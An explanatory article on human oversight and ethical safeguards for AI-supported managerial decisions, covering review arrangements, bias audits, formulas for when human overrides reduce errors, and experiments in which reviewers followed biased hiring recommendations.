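# Human oversight and ethical safeguards when AI supports managerial decisions

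## What human oversight and ethical safeguards are

Managers now use AI systems to help make many decisions, such as whom to interview, what price to charge, which worker takes which shift and whether to pay a claim. Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor such a system and can intervene to reduce its harms. An ethical safeguard is any rule, test, body or right, such as a bias audit or an appeal, that helps keep AI-supported decisions fair, lawful and open to challenge. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer, as distinct from the provider that built it) usually promises some of each. These promises mean little until one knows who reviews what, when, and with what power to change it.

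### From a score to a rejection

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hypothetical hiring system in which applicants record answers to interview questions on video. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants, turns them into a fit score between 0 and 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the score to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the job.

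Suppose an applicant has both problems. A person or a rule can still change what happens to her at six points:

1. Before anyone applies, the recruiter chooses which qualities the tool rewards, and the deployer can test the tool on different kinds of speaker.
2. When she applies, a notice can tell her that software will score the recording, which gives her a chance to ask for another format.
3. Once the recording is in, a warning tool can alert the manager to bad audio or a high rate of transcription errors.
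4. The manager sees the score and decides. He can accept the recommendation, or he can watch the recording and override it, which means deciding differently from what the AI recommended.
5. After a rejection, she can ask for the reasons and for a person to look at her file again.
6. Weeks later, someone who has never seen her file can compare the scores of different groups and switch the tool off.

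The reviewer, the person who sees the AI's recommendation and can accept or reject it, appears only at step 4. People also do plenty of design work in step 1, but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not count it as involvement in the decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that design ends long before any decision about a particular person, so it cannot change that person's result.

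### The definition and its layers

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. The definition is partly a response to regulation, particularly the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems.

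Oversight is "deliberate" only if somebody assigns the role and trains a person for it, so a manager who just glances at a score is not yet overseeing anything. To intervene, the person must understand when to act and have the control to do so. Because the definition ties effectiveness to the likelihood and severity of harm, even thousands of reviews are not effective oversight if they have no effect on harm.

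Human oversight can be effective to different degrees. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. Error detection is more demanding because the person has to spot wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the pair does better than either the person or the system would alone. A deployer that promises "a manager reviews every result" is promising at least error detection.

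One reviewer cannot do all of this, because some faults are invisible in a single file. Gaube and colleagues therefore split oversight into layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. In the hiring case the manager checks the audio quality and the transcription error rate for each applicant, and can ignore the score and judge the applicant independently.
- Systemic oversight deals with aggregate results. A technician watches a dashboard for benchmarks that drift out of bounds and for shifts in the ratings of subgroups, and can stop the scoring module.
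- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers assess whether the problems that others report are fairness problems, and can stop the module and propose a fix.

The layers only work if the people in them share information. A manager who sees three garbled transcripts in a morning has too few cases to tell whether they are part of a pattern. The technician can find out, but only if the manager reports them. The layers are roles, so one person may fill two. When the researchers filled in their documentation template for the hiring case, they found a risk of diffused responsibility between two formally designated overseers. Adding a second checker may therefore not double the amount of checking in an organisation.

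### How often a person has to act

A deployer also has to choose how closely people monitor the decisions. If a graduate scheme receives 2,000 applications and a fair look at each takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours.

If a person must approve each decision (practitioners call this "human in the loop"), nothing takes effect until the reviewer has accepted or rejected the recommendation. This takes 100 hours. Every applicant has a chance of being considered by a person, but reviewers are also most tempted to skip the review under this arrangement.

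When a person monitors the system and steps in on exceptions ("human on the loop"), the system's decisions stand unless something triggers a review, such as a transcription error rate above a set limit. If one application in twenty triggers a review, the reviewer reads 100 files in five hours. But no person reviews the file of an applicant with a clear recording and a wrong score. This oversight depends on the trigger, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, is sceptical of it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still not hand the case over if its designers gave it no mechanism for doing so.

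In the loosest arrangement, managers set the system's objectives and limits and check the overall results, perhaps once a month. This takes little extra time as the number of applicants grows, and it reveals differences between groups that nobody could see by reviewing files one at a time. But by the time the monthly figures show a gap, the organization has already sent that month's rejections.

Deployers should probably combine these. In the template by Gaube and colleagues, they state for each layer whether monitoring is continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event, which at least makes the choice explicit.

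### Safeguards besides the reviewer

The EDPS treats human oversight as one of several complementary measures. The others act at different moments and against different failures:

- Fairness limits built into the model constrain its outputs, for example by capping the gap between men's and women's selection rates. They aim to stop a model from repeating the discrimination in the records it learned from.
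- Bias audits test whether a system's results differ between groups, so that a gap does not persist unnoticed. The ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews from employers that automate recruitment decisions, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.
- Impact assessments set out, before the system goes live, whom it could harm and how. They aim to prevent the deployer from learning about a foreseeable problem from the first people it hurts. The law firm Edwin Coe, in Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, advises employers to complete one before they deploy a screening tool.
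- Ethics boards give people outside the project a say in whether and how it goes ahead, so that the team does not judge its own work. Their value depends on their powers. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.
- Codes of conduct write down what staff and suppliers may and may not do with a system. They guard against each manager improvising a private standard.
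- Training guards against misreading: a manager who takes a fit score of 60 for a 60 per cent chance of success in the job has misunderstood the tool, however carefully he reads the file.
- Notice tells people that an AI system plays a part in the decision, and so prevents its secret use.
- Explanation prevents decisions that nobody can answer. The EDPS sets the standard by its use: the explanation must be sufficient for the person to understand, review and challenge the decision.
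- Appeal stops an individual mistake from standing. Edwin Coe adds the condition that the person who hears it must have real authority and enough information to overturn the machine's output.

Notice, explanation and appeal depend on each other. An applicant who does not know that software scored her has no reason to ask how it did so, and without an explanation she has little to base an appeal on. These safeguards also rely on the rejected applicant to pursue the matter. A fairness limit or a bias audit protects people who never complain, but both apply to groups and may miss an individual error, such as a low score caused by a faulty microphone.

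### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were affected too.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Suppose 30 per cent of the people a manager chooses to hire leave within a year, compared with 20 per cent of those a hiring tool recommends. If the manager ignores the tool's scores from then on because one of its favourites turned out badly, he is exercising real control but making the hiring worse.

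Rubber-stamping is formal approval by a person who has not examined the case. The ICO describes a manager who receives each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. He was trained to review every score, but in practice he concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the reds as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked the button. It contrasts this with a recruiter who goes through all the scores and answers, has CVs and other material to hand, and then decides on each candidate, though a log of clicks might look the same in both cases.

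Rubber-stamping and automation bias are easy to confuse, but they may need different remedies. More time per file might help the manager, who did not look, but do little for the radiologists, who looked and were still swayed. A warning strong enough to cure automation bias may also push some reviewers into algorithm aversion, so any fix needs testing on both correct and wrong advice.

### Outcomes and process measures

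A changed outcome is a difference in what happens to people: fewer wrong decisions, smaller differences between groups, less harm from the remaining mistakes, or more successful appeals against wrong decisions. Process measures count activity, such as reviews held, staff trained and minutes spent per file.

The numbers of overrides and successful appeals do not by themselves measure the outcomes of oversight. A reviewer who overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations may have corrected 50 mistakes or made 50. The number of successful appeals rises when the appeal process gets better at finding errors, but also when the first decisions get worse. The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is more informative, but calculating it requires an independent estimate of how many decisions were wrong.

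Regulators use "meaningful" in two different senses. For the ICO, human involvement is meaningful if a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. For the EDPS, oversight is meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions. A manager who reads every file and has full authority but improves nothing would meet the ICO's definition but not the EDPS's. Findings that oversight is meaningful in the ICO's sense are therefore not evidence that it improves decisions. In its *Key findings* on recruitment, the ICO says that it looked at organisational processes and did not cover outcomes, so it reports potential harms but no actual ones.

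For group differences there is a simple outcome measure, the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group. Say 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the employer selects 90 of the women and 120 of the men:

(90 / 1,000) ÷ (120 / 1,000) = 9% / 12% = 0.75

Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny, so this ratio of 0.75 does. Selecting just six more women would raise it to exactly 0.8. Selecting eight fewer men would raise it slightly above 0.8 without helping any women. The ratio also ignores group size. Selecting 9 of 100 women and 12 of 100 men gives the same 0.75, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of three people. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 3 per cent of the time. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),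 which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, cautioned that meeting the four-fifths rule might not show that a procedure is lawful. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the agency suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on that rule or on statistical significance, which courts often use.

The rule's official standing is now in doubt because it comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. On 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House, for review, a final rule rescinding the guidelines' interpretive portions, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding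 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Those portions probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Rescission alone would not protect employers from claims over unequal selection rates, because those claims arise under Title VII itself.

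## When a human reviewer can improve a decision, in theory

In a yes/no decision, overriding the AI flips its answer, which corrects an error if the AI was wrong and creates one if it was right. Review therefore reduces errors only when overrides correct more errors than they create.

### The condition for fewer errors

Let e be the AI's error rate. Let h be the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and f the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that she overrides. The errors left after review are those she missed plus those she added:

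error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if

h·e > f(1 − e)

Suppose an insurer's AI recommends paying or denying 10,000 claims and is wrong on 8 per cent of them, so 800 recommendations are wrong and 9,200 are correct. A reviewer who overrides 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations (h) and 5 per cent of the correct ones (f) fixes 400 errors but adds 460, which raises the total from 800 to 860. She is ten times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, but there are 11.5 times as many correct ones. She would break even if she overrode about 4.3 per cent of the correct recommendations.

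A more accurate AI makes her task harder. If e falls to 2 per cent, the break-even f is about 1 per cent. At her old rates she would correct 100 errors and add 490, raising the total from 200 to 590.

In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. In the first example, only 400 of 860 (47 per cent) are right. The insurer can estimate this share without knowing e or h by having someone independently re-examine a sample of overrides.

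The condition is hard to meet at the rates researchers have measured. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44 per cent of planted errors and 10 per cent of correct outputs. A reviewer who overrode the AI at those rates would reduce errors only if it was wrong more than about 18.5 per cent of the time.

The formula holds only if there are two options and a right answer. When a manager overrides a wrong price, her new price may also be wrong. People also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that when a hiring tool selects too few women by its provider's own benchmark, the overseer or her supervisor often still has to judge whether the result is unfair. The formula also treats h and f as the same for every case and all errors as equally bad.

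Unequal costs can reverse the verdict. Suppose the insurer sends only denials to review. Every override then turns a denial into a payment, so the reviewer repairs wrong denials and adds wrong payments. If a wrong denial costs k times as much as a wrong payment, review pays when

k·h·e > f(1 − e)

with all three rates now measured among denials. At 8, 50 and 5 per cent, k must exceed 1.15. An insurer that thinks a wrong denial does three times the harm of a wrong payment should review its denials, even though the number of errors goes up. Reviewing payments at the same rates would repair the cheap errors and add expensive ones. By the same logic, an employer that would rather waste an interview than lose a good applicant should direct its reviewers to the low scores. Those are the files that the manager in the ICO's example barely looked at.

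### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The insurer can also choose claims for review by how certain the AI is. Assume that the 2,000 claims the AI is least certain about contain 480 of the 800 errors, and that the reviewer's rates stay the same.

| Arrangement | Claims reviewed | Errors repaired | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 400 | 460 | 860 |
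| Review the least certain | 2,000 | 240 | 76 | 636 |

Reviewing only the uncertain claims takes a fifth of the labour of reviewing them all and gives the best result. The AI is wrong on 24 per cent of the uncertain claims, so the reviewer could wrongly override almost 16 per cent of its correct decisions there before she added more errors than she repaired. It is wrong on only 4 per cent of the other 8,000 claims, where she would repair 160 errors and add 384.

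But reviewers may do worse on hard cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's two candidate answers to each of 122 items on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If the insurer's reviewers did the same, with h = 39% and f = 23%, selective review would leave about 963 errors, more than if no one reviewed the claims. The AI got 76 of those 122 items wrong, so they were probably much harder than the insurer's uncertain claims. Still, a deployer should measure h on the cases it sends to review.

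Selective review also leaves the 320 confident errors in place. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem in US food-assistance payments, where an AI flags likely errors and people check them. Even when the AI caught every error of the kinds it could detect, checking only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the error target, compared with 27 when unflagged cases also received ordinary review. The insurer would probably do better to check a random sample of its confident claims carefully than to skim all of them, since at these rates skimming adds more errors than it fixes.

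### What raises detection without raising false overrides

A reviewer has to get better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, not just become more sceptical. If she overrides the recommendations on a random 5 per cent of the insurer's claims, she corrects 40 errors and adds 460.

A model by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, helps to show where h and f come from. Suppose the reviewer first forms her own view, which is right with probability p, independently of the AI. With only two possible answers, she overrides when she disagrees with the AI and sticks to her view:

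h = p × (chance that she keeps a right view against wrong advice)

f = (1 − p) × (chance that she keeps a wrong view against right advice)

Across ten datasets, people kept their correct views 80 per cent of the time and their wrong ones 66 per cent of the time. At those rates, a reviewer who is right on 75 per cent of cases has h = 60% and f = 16.5%, while one who is right on 90 per cent has h = 72% and f = 6.6%. Greater skill at the underlying job therefore improves both rates. Yet even the 90 per cent reviewer would leave the insurer slightly worse off, because she would correct 576 errors and add 607.

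Few deployers can count on a reviewer who is more accurate than the AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often adopt AI because they expect it to outperform human experts. A less accurate reviewer can still help if she has information that the AI lacks. The hiring manager can listen to a recording that the software transcribed badly. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) note in *Budgeting Discretion* that public caseworkers draw on local knowledge that no central rule can fully encode. Such information makes the reviewer right in cases where the AI is wrong, which are the cases that determine h.

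A human reviewer who reads the same form as the AI may be misled by the same things. Berger and colleagues found signs of this. When a person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's advice agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

They propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct judgements. On cases that the AI got wrong, accuracy was about 12 points lower than with ordinary advice. So even here, independent judgement did not make the process better at catching the AI's errors, and the method suits an AI that is usually right.

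More time helps a reviewer find an error only if the evidence of it is in the file. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/T), where T is the average time it takes to find one. If T is five minutes, a reviewer finds 18 per cent of these errors in one minute, 45 per cent in three and 86 per cent in ten.

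Feedback is hard to get because reviewers usually see the results of only some decisions. An employer learns when someone it hired turns out badly, but hardly ever learns how a rejected applicant would have done. A reviewer who learns only from bad hires may become stricter without becoming more accurate. Deployers can supply some of the missing feedback by mixing test cases whose right answers they already know into the real ones.

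### Effort and incentives

A reviewer with enough information and time still needs the power to change a result and a reason to try. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (she can learn what she needs to know), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two are hard to sustain when the AI is nearly always right.

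Lijo models a worker who weighs the minutes she spends checking against the cost of the errors she would miss. Suppose again that finding an error takes five minutes on average. Repairing it takes ten, and a missed error costs 600 minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong in more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85 per cent, of cases. Above this threshold, her best checking time is 5 × ln(e / 0.85%) minutes:

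- If the AI is wrong 8 per cent of the time, she checks for about 11 minutes and finds 89 per cent of the errors.
- At 2 per cent she checks for about four minutes and finds 58 per cent.
- At 0.8 per cent she stops checking.

In both cases where she checks, 0.85 per cent of the finished work still contains an error. A better AI saves her time but doesn't make the results more accurate until it is good enough for her to stop checking. This can happen without laziness or automation bias. The insurer's earlier calculation may therefore have overstated the benefit of review, because it held h at 50 per cent while e fell to 2 per cent.

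Misplaced trust makes matters worse. If the AI is wrong in more than 8.5 per cent of cases and the worker believes its error rate is a tenth of the true rate, she saves about 12 minutes per case, but the total loss, including the effect of the extra errors, is 33.5 minutes. Lijo's paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiment used AI reviewers, which adjusted their checking in an all-or-nothing way. Researchers have also tested the prediction about falling effort on human recruiters.

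The calculation changes again if someone else bears the loss from errors. If the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes, her threshold rises from 0.85 per cent to 5 / (60 − 10), or 10 per cent. She would then check none of the insurer's claims, since the AI is wrong on only 8 per cent of them. Speed targets also raise her threshold, because they make each minute she spends checking count more against her. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, observes that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, Ford School, 2025).

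Blame affects whether a reviewer acts on her doubts. Suppose managers blame her four times as much for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong recommendation. If she wants to minimise expected blame, she overrides only when she is more than 80 per cent sure that the AI is wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The higher threshold lowers both her false override rate and her detection rate. If the AI makes few errors, this might reduce the total number of wrong decisions, but she would also accept many wrong recommendations that she had correctly doubted.

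Managers can have a similar effect if they question people who override often. Pokharel and colleagues model reviewers as having a fixed budget of overrides, so using one now leaves one fewer for later. The best policy is to override only if the gain exceeds the expected value of saving the override for another case. In records from homelessness services in St. Louis, a public-sector setting, caseworkers' override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, and their overrides shifted towards a type of housing when places in it opened up. The researchers caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the calendar pattern. But if they are right about the budget, two people with identical cases could get different results because one applied after the reviewer had already made as many overrides as her manager would tolerate.

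### Blame and distrust

Some critics think oversight policies can do harm beyond the errors that reviewers add. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that because the policies promise protection anyway, they legitimise flawed tools and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability, while frontline staff take the blame.

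He would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. A company has no electorate, but it can still require that evidence before launch.

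The argument depends on reviewers doing badly, and they do not always do so. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to check the requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. They relied on some incorrect recommendations but caught the majority of the AI's mistakes, and on most requirements they did better with the assistant than the assistant did alone. Green's claim that people cannot do this work is therefore too strong as a general rule. He is still right to demand evidence, because the insurer's reviewer caught half of the AI's errors and yet made the total worse.

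*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the clogged pipe that led to the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the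 reactor down.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made things worse, but argues that the people who designed the control room and cut corners on maintenance also had control, and that the coverage mostly left them out. Her cases show how blame can shift, but not how often it does. The operators took the blame for overriding an automatic system, so a claims reviewer who knows the story might conclude that it is safer to accept the AI's recommendation. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

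Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, would keep human overseers but design their role on the assumption that they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows the idea from democratic theory: voters can reasonably trust a government because elections, courts and the separation of powers do not rely on officials being trustworthy. From this he derives six principles, mainly for public institutions:

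- Justification: overseers have to show that they are competent for the task.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bad motives or biases matter less.
- Limited competence: no overseer holds all the power, and others check the checkers.
- Justiciability and accountability: affected people can challenge the decision and the oversight.
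- Transparency: outsiders can see how the oversight works.

These can conflict. Rotating auditors may protect their independence but reduces their experience, as Laux acknowledges, and groups can amplify their members' errors. Distrust can also worsen the problem of blame. If a second checker looks only at overrides, the reviewer's safest choice is to accept every recommendation. The checker should therefore also sample accepted recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

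### What error counts leave out

A reviewer who does not reduce errors may still be worth having. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, argue that human oversight also serves accountability and empathy. A person can be liable for an unfair decision, but an AI system cannot because it has no legal personality. A person can also respond to someone's circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly, learns of an undiagnosed health problem or of siblings who need care, and offers extra time or support.

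This is still partly about accuracy, because the teacher has obtained information that the marks did not contain. But a claimant may also want someone to listen to her and give reasons even if the answer stays the same, and an error count does not measure whether that happens. Many people think that she has a right to be heard and given reasons, and that deciding about her without this fails to respect her dignity.

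These reasons support a real hearing, which rubber-stamping does not provide. A reviewer who could not have changed the result is accountable only in the sense that Elish criticises. But these reasons do not require a person to review every case, since an appeal can give a hearing to everyone who asks for one.

In the worked example, if the insurer has a person review all 10,000 claims for the sake of dignity, it accepts 60 more wrong decisions. That may be defensible, but some of the added errors will be wrongful denials, and those claimants also have a right to fair treatment.

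## Laboratory experiments on whether reviewers catch bad advice

At work, people often can't tell whether an AI's recommendation was wrong, or what the reviewer would have decided without it. Experimenters can address this by randomly assigning people to a better AI, a worse AI or no AI, and comparing their decisions. Some also use cases with known right answers, so they can see whether people improve on the AI.

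### Professionals with a "fair" or a discriminatory AI

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether HR and banking professionals would resist an AI that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which began by creating a pool of applicants from members of the public in Italy and Germany. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (about €4.30), which was tripled through an investment, and chose how much to send back. A good hire was therefore someone who had done many sums, and a good borrower someone who had returned a lot.

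The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30 per cent. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were right about 91 to 92 per cent of the time and the fair ones 84.5 per cent, while a model that rejected everyone would have been right 70 per cent of the time. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not keep a separate set of applicants for testing.

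In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one. The AI graded each applicant on every characteristic and overall. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and people with the fair AI that relying on it would not. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

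The professionals followed the two AIs equally, and neither very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. Professionals with an AI earned no more than those without.

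Both AIs still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices away from Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

An AI can reverse a preference even when people mostly ignore it, because small effects add up when they all favor the same group. Suppose that managers without AI choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If the AI grades the man higher in nearly every pair, and this changes only five choices, the managers now choose the woman in 47. An employer that sees its managers often disagreeing with the AI might conclude that they are correcting its bias, even though the bias is still changing their decisions.

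Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate at which people followed the AI's advice as algorithm aversion, and say that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own discriminatory preferences, but their data support a weaker claim. People who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but by about the same amount whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. An employer that audits only the AI's recommendations would miss the effect of these preferences, so it needs to audit the final decisions too.

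The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They trusted AI to analyse data but much less to judge the softer qualities that come out in an interview. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right, and asked for more guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, along with data on their own performance and possible biases. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the profession, but their answers suggest that managers may accept recommendations they recognise as unfair because they think the company wants them to,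 a problem that better training in spotting errors would not solve.

### Equally qualified candidates and a racially biased AI

People followed an AI much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Half were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

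In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Two candidates were White, and another two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. Their names and the student and heritage groups they belonged to indicated their race. A language model had written these four résumés, and the researchers had selected ones that human raters considered about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had chosen two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often participants chose both White candidates.

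Each participant did one round without AI, one with neutral simulated AI recommendations, one with moderately biased ones and one with severely biased ones. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models favoured White candidates. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

| AI recommendations | Mostly White choices, high-status jobs | Mostly White choices, low-status jobs |
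|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Choices were roughly balanced without AI and with neutral AI, with no statistically significant differences between the two conditions. With a moderately biased AI, people favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. With a severely biased AI, they favoured its preferred group about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 per cent for low-status ones.

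Doubting the AI's advice did little to stop people from following it. Participants who called its recommendations poor still shifted their choices by about 45 percentage points when it severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the severe bias matched common stereotypes, but shifted them by about 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. This could mean that people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it. However, this analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after making their choices.

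Some participants took an implicit association test before the screening and others after it. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, here to see whether they associate White people with high status. According to the University of Washington, bias dropped by 13 per cent among those who took it first. The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks did affect how people chose for high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between individual groups was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also report the effect on which candidates people chose overall, which does not establish that the test made anyone less likely to follow a biased AI. An employer should not rely on such a test as a safeguard without trying it on its own reviewers.

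### Why people followed one AI more than the other

The 55 per cent in the Joint Research Centre experiment is the share of pairs in which people chose the higher-graded applicant, while the 90 per cent in the Washington experiment is the share of rounds in which the AI's preferred group got two of the three places. The gap is too big to be explained entirely by this slight difference in measurement.

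The most important difference is probably whether following the AI led to a worse choice. In the Washington experiment, the four serious candidates were equally qualified and the participant had to give one group an extra place, so she could use the AI to break the tie without making the shortlist worse. Following it was unfair across many rounds, but in a single round there was no error for her to catch. The experiment is therefore not evidence that people would accept a clearly weaker candidate 90 per cent of the time because an AI recommended him.

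In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so the professionals had reasons of their own to prefer one. Before the professionals chose, the researchers also asked about their preferences and showed them a summary of their answers, which may have encouraged them to stick to those preferences.

The experiments also paid participants differently. Wilson and colleagues paid everyone $8.65 for about 25 minutes, regardless of what they chose. The professionals in Italy and Germany earned more if they chose well, which gave them a reason to think about each pair. It should also have given them a reason to follow the AI, which would have earned them more, but they got no feedback that could have shown them this.

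The displays may also have mattered. The professionals saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, so those with the generic AI could see that it gave a man a plus and a woman a minus for gender. The Washington participants saw only which candidates the AI recommended. They also believed that the researchers wanted to know whether AI made the same choices as people and saved time, whereas the professionals had received an explicit message about discrimination. The professionals worked in HR or banking, while most of the Washington participants had little or no experience of hiring.

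Because these factors all differed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Giving HR professionals equally qualified candidates, or paying online participants for choosing well, would help to separate them. Until someone runs such experiments, an employer should probably worry most about close calls. If 40 good applicants compete for ten interviews, many of the choices will be close, and even a conscientious reviewer may let the AI make them.

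### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Neither of these experiments reports how often people overrode wrong recommendations. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, in his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, comes closer, because he knew the right answer for every applicant. It also tests a prediction, shared by Lijo's model, that people check less when the AI is more accurate. Dell'Acqua goes further and argues that a better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions.

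In his model, a recruiter can find out for certain whether a candidate is good by spending effort C. She does so only if, after seeing the AI's advice, she puts the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, she examines the file when that chance is between 20 and 80 per cent, and otherwise trusts the AI. A more accurate AI moves her estimates for more candidates towards 0 or 100 per cent, so she examines fewer files and misses some errors that she would have caught.

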